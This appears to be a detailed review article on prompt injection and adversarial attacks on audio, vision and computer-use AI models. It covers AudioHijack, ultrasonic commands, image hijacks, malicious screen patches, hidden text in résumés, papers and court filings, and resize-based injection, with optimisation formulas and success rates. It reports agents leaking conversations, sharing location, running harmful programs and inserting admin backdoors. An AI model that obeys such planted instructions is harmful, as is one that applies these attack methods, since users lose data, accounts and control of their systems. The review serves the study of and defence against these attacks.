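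The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral before publication. Microsoft replied, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the study tested the model directly under controlled conditions, and that developers who build products on it can add further protection. Mistral did not answer *IEEE Spectrum*'s request for comment. Microsoft's description of the study is fair. The researchers wrote the tool definitions themselves and did not attack any finished product, phone or smart speaker, and they list this as a limitation. But Microsoft's statement contains no evidence that the further protection would stop the attack, and the defences the researchers tried had mixed results.

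### Inaudible commands are a different attack

AudioHijack alters sound that people can hear, and it uses no ultrasound or hidden spoken command. The researchers gave the altered recording to the model as input instead of playing it near a listening device. They ran the open models locally, used placeholder addresses and reported no victims. Futurism misdescribed the experiments when it reported that hackers could embed "inaudible sounds" in a background video or podcast and hijack a smart speaker or phone. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also calls the attack "inaudible" and wrongly classifies the research as an incident that caused direct harm.

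Inaudible commands do exist, and they work on a different principle. DolphinAttack, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues published in 2017, takes an ordinary spoken command and shifts it above the range of human hearing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, give the signal as

s(t) = [1 + m · x(t)] · cos(2πft)

where x is the spoken command, f an ultrasonic frequency and m the strength of the modulation. People can't hear s. A microphone, however, does not respond in perfect proportion to the sound that reaches it, and its output includes a small component proportional to s². Squaring the formula produces, among other things, the term m · x(t), which is the original command at its original pitch. The command thus becomes audible speech again inside the microphone, and the speech recogniser receives it as if someone had spoken.

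Xia, Chen and Xu introduced NUIT, short for "near-ultrasound inaudible trojan", in 2023. It uses the victim's speaker to attack the victim's microphone with sound close to the upper limit of hearing. NUIT needs a microphone that is listening at the right moment, but AudioHijack doesn't need one, because its payload is in the audio file and takes effect when the model processes it. A filter that removes ultrasound could in principle stop an ultrasonic command. So could a model that refuses commands from strangers, since the command is still language. Neither measure addresses AudioHijack's reverberation pattern, which is within the audible range.

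### Commands played while the user speaks

In July 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues tested an attack closer to the scenario in the press reports. Their attacker has no access to the model's weights and plays a command near the user while they are talking to an assistant. The command is real speech, which the group disguised in ten ways. Some versions were ultrasonic or very high-pitched, some resembled noise, and others were audible but hard to follow because they were very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language. The group also put a short phrase before each command to make it seem that the user's task had ended or that the system had issued an update.

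The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average in tests of 11 models on 200 pairs of user requests and malicious commands, using simulated tools. The average was 82% for the DolphinAttack version, 72% for foreign-language commands and 6% for whispered commands. Attacks whose opening phrase announced that the previous task was complete succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 20% for those whose opening phrase imitated the model's own reasoning.

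Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's rate may be lower only because it failed to understand the malicious commands, which would not make it safer in any useful sense. Without an attack, it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These attacks also disrupt the user's request instead of only adding something to a normal reply. Across the models, the share of user requests completed correctly fell from 76% without an attack to 25% with one. A user whose request goes unanswered may repeat it or look at the screen. The benchmark pairs each command with a particular request, so it doesn't measure how context-agnostic the attack is, meaning how often one fixed recording works across many requests. However, the method doesn't depend on knowing the request in advance.

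The group then played the attacks through the air. With the source half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the source faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands still worked in most trials at two to five metres, but there were only 12 of these.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether people would notice their attacks, which Chen and colleagues did not. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory used a Doubao AI smartphone without knowing when an attack would come. They seldom noticed the inaudible commands, which the phone carried out about 60% of the time. They noticed short pulses of sound, and they often heard dialect commands without understanding them. In a separate demonstration, an inaudible command made the phone share the user's live location by text message. The ultrasonic attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier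 and a special speaker near the phone, so an ordinary online video could not have delivered them. The group reported its findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but does not claim that either has confirmed or fixed the problem.

### Plain speech in a recording

An attacker could also leave the speech undisguised. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) inserted speech into recordings and gave them to five models. In the most relevant test, the recording was a reading of a paper's abstract, and the user typed a question about it. The injected speech contained a different question about the same abstract, and the attack succeeded if the model answered that question instead.

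OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio-preview answered the wrong question 97% of the time, compared with 90% for Qwen2-Audio, 52% for SALMONN, 8% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 6% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Across the study's tests, models that followed instructions better tended to be more vulnerable, though five models are too few to establish a pattern. Some of the injected sounds contained no instruction. The noise of a flushing toilet, for example, led a model to say that an office conversation was taking place in a bathroom.

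Hou and colleagues used synthetic voices, did not hide the injected speech and did not try gradient-based attacks. The injected questions were also harmless, so a model had less reason to reject them than a command to send private data to a stranger. Despite these differences from the other studies, the results suggest that a model can resist spoken questions and still be vulnerable to other audio attacks. Qwen-Omni-Turbo ignored 92% of the injected questions, but the commands that Liu, Li and colleagues played over the user's voice succeeded against it 56% of the time. Phi-4-Multimodal resisted spoken questions better than any other model in the 2025 study, yet AudioHijack made it misuse tools in 78% to 92% of tests. A model can apparently learn to treat speech in a recording as content and remain vulnerable to a recording that contains no spoken instruction.

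## Images and screenshots that redirect a model

Before AudioHijack, researchers had found that one altered picture could make a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, give a reply the attacker chose to many different requests. Later work extended this from chatbots to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These attacks work well on models whose weights the attacker has. They mostly fail on other models, and researchers disagree about what should count as a success.

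### Image hijacks

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, work that first circulated in 2023, gave a general recipe called Behaviour Matching. The attacker specifies a behaviour B, which gives the wanted output for every user context c, and then searches for the image x̂ that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over contexts c of L( M(x̂, c), B(c) )

M is the model and L is the loss. AudioHijack targets one fixed reply, but here the target output can change with the context. An attacker who wants the model to email the user's conversation to a stranger needs this, because every conversation is different. The researchers took their contexts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions unrelated to the image, and tested most of the attacks on instructions they had not used to create them.

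Researchers built four types of image attack. The first made the model reply with a fixed sentence that sent the user to a malicious site. The second made it write a tool call that emailed the conversation to the attacker. The third was a jailbreak. The fourth made the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

The fourth type needed a variant called Prompt Matching, because it is hard to write thousands of answers consistent with a false claim. The group put the claim into the model's prompt, recorded the model's output, and searched for an image with the same effect as the prompt. They matched the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of the final text. A false claim about where the Eiffel Tower stands doesn't change the answer to "What is the capital of the United States?", so the text would provide no useful signal for the search, but the probabilities behind it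 can still shift slightly.

The table shows success rates on LLaVA, an open model. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the first column gives the largest change allowed to any of them.

| Largest change | Fixed sentence | Leaked conversation | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
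| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues correctly claim that all four types of attack succeed more than 80% of the time. However, the false-fact attack reached that rate only when the image did not have to resemble an ordinary picture, so the abstract's remark that the attacks need only small changes does not apply to it.

The group also tried attacks confined to a square within a larger image, which is closer to what someone who controls one picture on a web page could do. When the square always appeared in the same place and covered 7% of the image, it made the model produce the fixed sentence 95% of the time but leak the conversation only 4% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably, and the leak succeeded in at most 36% of tests, even when the square covered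 four-fifths of the image.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. LLaVA was a leading open model in 2023. Bailey and colleagues considered a hypothetical assistant with access to a user's email and the ability to act. Researchers have since attacked agents that operate computers, and have studied much more closely how these attacks transfer to other models.

### From screenshot to action

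*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that carry out requests by taking screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes. The attacker alters a single patch of the screen, called a malicious image patch, such as the picture in a social media post or part of the desktop background. Several stages separate the patch from an action on the computer, and each one restricts the attacker.

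The agent first takes a screenshot, which stores every colour value as a whole number, so the attacker's changes must be whole numbers too. They must also be small enough to escape notice and confined to the patch, which covered about a seventh of the screen in these experiments.

A program called a screen parser then finds the buttons, links, text and pictures, draws a numbered box around each, and writes a description of them for the model. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first and computed the perturbation on the marked-up screenshot. This is valid only if the parser would produce the same boxes and descriptions for the altered screen, and if no box crosses the patch, since the attacker can't alter a box. When a box crossed a patch whose position was fixed, the group chose a different picture. They also checked regularly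 whether the alterations had caused the parser to draw new boxes. This never happened, probably because the changes were so small.

Next, software resizes the screenshot to fit the model. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and can erase fine detail, so the search has to include the resizing step. The group replaced the resizing function with an approximation that has a gradient.

The model receives the resized screenshot along with text that the attacker doesn't write: the user's request, the system prompt, a record of earlier steps and the parser's description. This text came to about 4,000 tokens on the desktop, where the parser found 18 elements, and about 5,200 on the social media site, where it found 62.

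Finally, software extracts commands from the model's output and runs them, but only if they are in exactly the right format. A patch that merely nudges the agent towards something harmful leaves it to write the commands itself, and the group found that agents often failed at this. They therefore made the patch produce the entire malicious program, y, word for word:

minimise over δ: L( M( text, resize( marked-up screenshot + δ ) ), y )

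with δ zero outside the patch, no value of δ above the limit, and the parser's output unchanged

The search stopped when every token of y had a probability above 99%. One program was 33 tokens long and the other 52. At exactly 99% per token, a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would complete the first program 72% of the time (0.99³³) and the second 59% of the time (0.99⁵²). A model that always picks the most likely token would complete both every time. Attack success therefore depends partly on temperature, a setting the attacker doesn't control.

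### New requests, new screens and a new parser

The tests used Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. One of the two malicious programs used up the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the program exactly.

The group first built each patch for one request on one screen, where it always worked. With new requests on the same screen, the patches succeeded 57% to 100% of the time if the model always picked the most likely token, and 31% to 66% with random sampling. With the same request on a new screen, they never succeeded. For an agent, then, a change to the rest of the screen, such as moved icons, can hinder the attack more than a change to the user's request.

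Building each patch for 12 requests and 12 screens at once largely solved this problem. The table shows results for these patches, first when the model always picks the most likely token and then with random sampling. The "new" requests and screens are 12 of each that the group did not use to build the patches.

| Setting and program | Familiar requests and screens | New requests and screens | New requests, screens and parser |
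|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory | 100% / 93% | 100% / 89% | 59% / 36% |
| Desktop, website | 100% / 93% | 100% / 90% | 40% / 24% |
| Social media, memory | 100% / 90% | 100% / 75% | 62% / 29% |
| Social media, website | 100% / 92% | 100% / 84% | 98% / 71% |

These rates are high for an output that has to be exact, but the new screens were fairly similar to the familiar ones. Icons moved around the desktop but never covered the patch, and the posts on the social media page changed but the malicious post always came first. Changing the parser, which alters both the boxes and the text the model receives, lowered the success rate much more than changing the request did.

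A real agent would usually encounter the patch in the middle of a task. To test this, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, let it navigate there from an empty desktop, and then inserted the patch into the screenshot. On new screens, when the agent always chose the most likely next token, the memory program succeeded 67% of the time and the website program 42%, compared with 100% for both at the start of a task. With random sampling, the rates were 45% and 38%, but at that setting the agent itself usually failed to reach the site.

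One patch can also work on several models if the attacker designs it for all of them. The group built one for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and with random sampling it succeeded at least 92% of the time on each. On a fourth version, which they had left out, the patch made the model slightly more likely to output the malicious program but did not transfer effectively. This failure is striking because the original three included a close relative of the fourth, the same 90-billion-parameter model after further training to follow instructions.

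Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a very low success rate would matter. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. But the calculation assumes that all those agents come across a patch, and the low rate has to cover both the chance that an agent comes across one and the chance that it runs on a model the attacker prepared for.

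### Disturbing a reply and delivering a target

An exact match is the strictest measure of success, and much of the literature uses a looser one. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) computed an image meant to make a model begin every answer with a phrase of agreement, even when the request was harmful. They trained the image on 150 questions, a third of them harmful, and tested it on SafeBench, a collection of harmful requests. A classifier that did not see the request judged whether each reply was unsafe.

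An image trained to make models produce a variety of agreeable phrases led to unsafe replies 65% to 93% of the time on the four open models it was built for, compared with 2% to 19% without the image. Training the image on only one phrase lowered the rate to 21% to 48%. These results are good evidence that an image can undermine safety training, but they don't measure how often an image can make an assistant deliver a particular message, such as a web address chosen by a third party. The attack counted as a success if the reply was unsafe, whether or not it contained the phrase.

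Liu and Lao built *VisInject* to measure separately whether an attack changes the reply and whether the reply contains what the attacker wanted. The reply changed in 66.4% of their comparisons and contained what the attacker wanted in 0.76%, but the breakdown by model affects how to interpret the 66.4%. In the table below, a program identifies "any change" by comparing the wording of the two replies in each comparison, and an AI judge decides what counts as "substantial change".

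| Model | Any change | Substantial change | Any trace of the target | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79% | 0.9% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56% | 1.0% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 99% | 63% | 1.6% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2,205 |

The 66.4% is an average of three models whose replies nearly always changed and one, BLIP-2, whose replies never did, so it doesn't represent any of them. Among the other three, 1.1% of replies contained some trace of the target. The program also counts mere rewording as a change. By the AI judge's stricter standard, 46.6% of replies across all four models changed substantially, about 62 times the share with any trace of the target. Liu and Lao give a ratio of roughly 90 for this comparison too, but that figure is correct only for the program's looser measure.

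"Any trace" is a loose standard. Of the 50 replies in this group, 31 contained only a fragment on the same theme, such as a mention of advertisements when the target was a sales slogan. Another 17 contained something in the same category, such as "account number" where the attacker wanted "card number". The other two contained the target verbatim, and in both cases the target was a web address and the model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B. No reply contained any trace of the target phrase that imitated a prompt injection.

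In Liu and Lao's tests, the four screenshots and documents produced 29 successes in 3,780 comparisons (0.77%), and the three photographs produced 21 in 2,835 (0.74%). A scanned bill produced the most, and a screenshot of a chat produced none. Liu and Lao report that successes cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would look natural. Their best examples fit this pattern, but the 50 successful replies as a whole do not.

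### What VisInject does not refute

The low delivery rates come from *VisInject*'s two-stage method. The first stage computes an image that carries the signal, and in the second, another network transfers the signal to an ordinary picture and tends to lose the exact wording. Liu and Lao computed the first-stage images with Rahmatullaev and colleagues' method but didn't test those images separately, so we can't tell from their results how much the second stage lost.

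Comparison with image hijacks suggests that the second stage made the attack much less effective. Both studies allowed colour values to change by up to 16. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised the picture itself, got their exact sentence from LLaVA 99% of the time, while *VisInject* got its exact phrase 0.03% of the time. The studies used different models, so the second stage may not account for the whole difference. The *VisInject* result doesn't show that directly optimised images fail, and both Bailey's hijacks and Aichberger's patches passed a test of exact wording. But it does show that an attacker can't yet paste a working payload onto any photograph with little effort, at least with this method.

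BLIP-2's immunity is also hard to interpret. The model compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, and Liu and Lao suggest that this might filter out an attack. They add that the second stage may have removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2, or that the search may have favoured the other models. They did not run the experiment that would help distinguish these explanations. An earlier result suggests that compression alone is not enough. Bailey and colleagues built one image to attack both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which has the same kind of compression as BLIP-2. InstructBLIP produced the exact sentence 81% of the time. However, that image started from a black or random picture instead of a photograph.

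The scores also call for some caution because no person checked them. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies, and the "human labeller" that the paper describes as a check was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed well on whether a reply contained the target, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the judgment doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but not that people would agree with it. The problem matters least for verbatim successes, which anyone can find with a text search, and most for the thematic fragments that make up the majority of the 50.

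A high success rate in this field often refers to something other than delivering an instruction. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 20 aimed mainly to make a model's answers wrong and 21 to defeat its safety training. Another 14 aimed mainly to control the model's behaviour, which is what a third party with a payload usually wants.

### Transfer between vision-language models

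An attacker without the target model's weights has to build an image using other models and rely on it transferring to the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such images transfer among more than 40 open models. They computed images that made a model answer harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. Each image worked across many requests on the model it was built for, but on almost no others. This was true whether or not the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training.

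An image built to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model tested. It took about as many steps to compute as an image for one model. The failure on other models was surprising because, in earlier work on text and on image classifiers, attacks built against several models at once had transferred better.

The group then tried an easier case, using models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image built for one of them raised the harmfulness score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the original. In another test, they built an image to attack a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. This suggests that further training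 of the same model can disable an image even if nobody designed a defence against it, which might limit how long a payload stays usable.

The attack transferred strongly only when the group attacked eight close relatives of the target together. Even then, it failed on a model that differed only in that its developers had at first trained the connector between the image encoder and the language model separately. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that this connector matters a great deal. They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The search can therefore easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models it was given, and using eight models may not be enough to prevent this.

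They claim only that serious efforts to make transferable attacks had mostly failed, not that such attacks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. Other results also suggest that transfer is difficult. Bailey and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0% when they moved hijacks between LLaVA and BLIP-2 in either direction, and again when they built an image for two models and tried it on BLIP-2. In the second case, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that is the usual average per token, the typical probability of each token in the target sentence rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%, still far too low to produce the sentence.

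Rahmatullaev and colleagues claim that one image works across different architectures. They tested this on each of their four models, using an image built for the other three. On LLaVA, unsafe replies rose from 18.5% to 31.4%. On the other three models, the rates were 2.3%, 5.0% and 2.6% with the image, and 1.9%, 2.9% and 3.4% without it. The claim is too broad, because the only clear increase was on the model with the weakest safety training.

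AudioHijack's partial transfer between two Mistral models doesn't show that sound transfers better, because the audio and image studies differ in too many ways.

### Recent results on commercial models

Some image attacks work on closed commercial models by making the model misidentify what a picture shows. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5 (GPT-5.5 in some captions), Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that small computed changes to an image can fool recent commercial models even when the attacker has no access to their weights.

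*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports improvements over earlier methods on three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. These results come from a stronger version of the attack, which combines several source models with varied copies of each picture. The paper uses this version because, under ordinary conditions, attacks transfer less well to commercial models than to open ones, which are more similar to the models the attacker can study.

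These findings don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. As Bailey and colleagues had already pointed out, such attacks alter the data in a picture, whereas a hijack hides an instruction in it. The first kind transfers better, plausibly because image encoders, however they were built, have all learned to recognise dogs and elephants, which gives an attacker a target that most models share. There may be no such shared target for "email this conversation to a stranger". Bailey and colleagues, like Bagdasaryan's group before them, could not bring an image's vectors close enough to those of a written command to have the same effect.

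An attack that only makes a model misperceive an image can still cause harm. Aichberger and colleagues cite work in which Wu and colleagues made an image-captioning model produce misleading descriptions, which steered an agent towards harmful actions. An agent that chooses products from their pictures could likewise make a bad purchase without receiving any instruction from the attacker. But this gives the attacker much less control than a patch that makes the model write out a program, and its effect depends on what the user has asked the agent to do. A false picture may mislead someone who asks for a product comparison but may not affect someone who asks for a translation of the same page.

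The evidence that altered pixels can carry a hidden instruction to a commercial model is much weaker. Liu and Lao uploaded one of their successful pictures, a screenshot of code altered to make a model produce a web address, to GPT-4o. The model remarked on the distortion, transcribed the code correctly and did not mention the address. Liu and Lao tried only one picture and kept no transcript, so their test shows little about GPT-4o and doesn't cover later models. An attacker may do better with readable text in the picture, which requires no access to any model's weights.

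## How a payload can lie in media until a model reads it

Hidden words in a document do nothing when a person opens the file. They can sit on a web page or in an archive for years without harming anyone, because they take effect only through a model. A payload is dormant as long as no model able to act on it has processed it. (An instruction that an assistant has already read and saved in its memory is not dormant in this sense, even if the assistant acts on it weeks later.) Five conditions must hold before a dormant payload does what its author wanted:

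1. The file reaches a model.
2. The payload survives the software in between, which may compress a recording, shrink a picture or extract the text of a document.
3. The model can perceive the payload.
4. The model treats the payload as an instruction and not just as content.
5. The model has the means to act on it.

The list applies to payloads in ordinary language. A computed perturbation need not contain any instruction, so instead of separate conditions for perceiving and obeying, there is only the condition that the altered sound or image must still push this particular model towards the attacker's output.

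### One recording and two systems

Suppose someone in an online meeting quietly plays a spoken sentence telling any AI assistant to email the notes to an outside address. The meeting software saves the recording to the company's shared drive. The table compares what happens when the file is processed by a program that only transcribes speech and by an assistant that can send email.

| Condition | Transcription program | Assistant that can send email |
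|---|---|---|
| The file reaches a model | Yes, once someone wants a transcript | Yes, once someone asks about the meeting |
| The payload survives | Probably, since speech compression keeps words intelligible | Probably, for the same reason |
| The model can perceive it | Yes, if the sentence is loud enough | Yes, if the sentence is loud enough |
| The model treats it as an instruction | No, it writes the sentence down like any other | Perhaps |
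| The model can act on it | No, it produces only a transcript | Yes |

The transcription program doesn't act on the payload, but it copies the sentence into the transcript. If an employee later gives the transcript to the assistant, the assistant reads the sentence as text, and nothing shows that it was barely audible. A perturbation can't spread this way, because a transcript doesn't preserve the sound.

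With the assistant, the outcome depends mainly on whether the model obeys, which varies a great deal. The five models that Hou and colleagues tested answered a question spoken in a recording, instead of the user's own, between 6% and 97% of the time. The overall chance of success is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(success) = P(reaches a model) × P(survives) × P(perceived) × P(obeyed) × P(able to act)

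With hypothetical values of 50%, 90%, 90%, 5% and 50%, the product is about 1%. If the company then gives every assistant an email tool, the last value rises to 100% and the product doubles, even though the recording is unchanged.

### Hidden text that people have found

A PDF can hold machine-readable text that doesn't match the visible page. An attacker can set words in white on a white background, shrink them to one point, or place them beyond the edge of the page or behind a picture. Software that extracts the text gives the model these words along with the visible ones, but software that sends the model a picture of each page may lose them. The same file can therefore deliver its payload in one product and not in another.

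The largest body of evidence comes from résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment technology company hireEZ between July 2019 and December 2025. Their detector found text that people can't see, then used a language model to judge whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

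The group calls this a lower bound, which is too confident, because the true share could be above or below 1%. In hand checks on part of the data, about 86% of the detector's flags were correct. At that rate, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags would be correct, or 0.9% of all résumés. The checkers found nothing in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as harmless, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 3%.

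More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instruction. Their hidden text consisted of lists of skills, requirements copied from the job advertisement or invented experience. Such text can affect a model's output if the model treats it as true. The study's percentages and counts imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of those examined, contained actual instructions. All the payloads were in readable language, with none of the computed strings that dominate much academic research. The study did not test whether the hidden text influenced any hiring decisions.

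Web pages contain more instructions, but many of them come from the sites' owners. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Some told crawlers not to reuse the content, and others were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were attempts to extract confidential data. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would never process those.

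Khodayari and colleagues also found that models usually don't comply with these payloads. In 5,200 trials where 13 models had to summarise pages, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

The hidden text in research papers was a more direct attempt to gain an advantage. After *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice in July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with instructions for AI reviewers. Fifteen had a sentence or two requesting praise, acceptance or both, and three had detailed instructions on which strengths and trivial weaknesses the review should mention. Lin searched for known phrases, so he would have missed other wordings, and authors could have removed their instructions before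 posting a paper publicly.

Nobody has shown that any of the 18 swayed a real review. That could only have happened if a reviewer gave the paper to a model, which many publishers forbid. Lin cites experiments in which injected text raised a model's average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A payload that works only when the reviewer asks for a neutral opinion depends more on the request than its wording suggests.

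A payload in a Connecticut court filing was still dormant when the court found it. According to the court's order, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, a man representing himself put instructions in tiny white type into a motion dated 24 July 2026. The text instructed any AI model to side with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space, and that the judge said the court does not use AI to review its records.

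404 Media then uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one informal test of one product. The judge let the case continue but required the plaintiff to file on paper, which removes white text. The plaintiff objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning.

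In Brazil, hidden text reached a model. *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Mintz, describes how two lawyers used white letters to tell a court's AI systems not to challenge their petition. The court fined them. JetStream, a security company, reports that the court's AI tool had detected and blocked the text.

### Hidden text that changed a model's work

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested hidden text in synthetic résumés ranked by two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. The text could raise a candidate's rank when few rivals had it, but the advantage shrank as more résumés carried it and disappeared when most or all of them did. Such a payload can become less useful as other applicants copy it, even if the model never changes. If the true share of résumés with hidden text is near 1%, as among hireEZ's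 résumés, most applicants who try it still have few rivals doing the same.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that false qualifications work better than instructions, because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction fits none of them. *ResumeShield* (2026) presents this as a finding of their study, but they offered it as a hypothesis and did not measure it.

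*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026), a post dated November 2026, tested more closely which text a model treats as instructions and which as content. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version had five ordinary problems and an optional challenge. The other looked the same on the page, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, a question about the assistant's identity, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction to repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

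Both assistants solved the sixth problem, which neither did with the ordinary quiz. Neither repeated the phrase, complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity. The payload therefore worked, but each assistant also remarked that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, so nobody who read the answer sheet was deceived. Howard ran each version once per assistant, which shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

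The sixth problem probably succeeded because it looked like part of the job the user had requested. If the user had asked for a translation of the quiz, the model might have translated the problem instead of solving it. Disguising an instruction as part of a task can therefore make a model follow it, but can also limit the payload to one kind of request.

### Words inside pictures

Pictures can hide text from software as well as from people. In July 2026 DeepKeep, a security company, announced an attack it calls InkJect. An attacker puts a picture containing an instruction into a public code repository, where a coding assistant processes it during ordinary work. In one version the letters are white or nearly white on a white background. In the other they are too tilted or distorted for character-recognition software to read, but the model can still read them.

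*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that gave the attacker access. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all followed hidden instructions in both versions, according to the Russian news report *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026). DeepKeep says the models would have refused the same commands if they had been written as ordinary text.

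These are a vendor's claims about its own discovery, and neither report gives a success rate. Independent evidence is mixed on whether pictures are a special weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Across all models, 3.1% of attempts succeeded against agents that work from screenshots, and 4.8% succeeded against agents that call tools. But attacks on screenshot agents succeeded more often than attacks on tool-calling agents for Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%). The competition did not require the text on the screen to be invisible, so it doesn't test InkJect directly.

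Another technique hides the words until software shrinks the picture. Suppose a program keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, or one in 16. An attacker can draw letters using only those pixels. At full size they are scattered specks, but in the small picture they stand side by side and form words. Real programs usually blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to solve for a picture x that looks ordinary and satisfies

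T(x) ≈ τ

where T is the resizing step and τ is a picture of the instruction. *Visual Instruction Injection*, a set of online notes, gives this account with reference to the security company Trail of Bits, which described the technique in 2025. Resizing can destroy a computed perturbation, but here it makes the payload legible. The calculation fits one resizing method, so a service that changes its method may disable the payload without intending to. And even if the words do appear, the model may still refuse to follow them.

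Arntz (2026) reports in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that other payloads remain unreadable until a model with suitable tools decodes them.

### Which payloads last

Someone who leaves a payload in a public place can't know which model will read it. Of the two main kinds of payload, perturbations plausibly become less effective as models change, while ordinary sentences become more effective. A perturbation exploits the weights of a particular model, so it may stop working when the provider replaces that model. An ordinary sentence needs a model that can read it, follow it and act on it. If today's assistant can't read faint letters or send email but next year's can, the same file may start to work. These predictions are based on how the payloads work, and tests across model versions only partly support them.

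The evidence mostly suggests that perturbations lose their effect as models change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an altered image lost most of its effect after a model made two more passes through its training data. Newer commercial models also resist some computed images better. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists attack success rates for image captioning of 81% against GPT-4o, 56% against GPT-5, 79% against Gemini 2.5 and 8% against Claude 4.5, so the choice of developer may matter more than the model's age. These figures don't come from testing one stored image on successive models. A perturbation may keep its full effect if a company downloads an open model and runs it unchanged for years.

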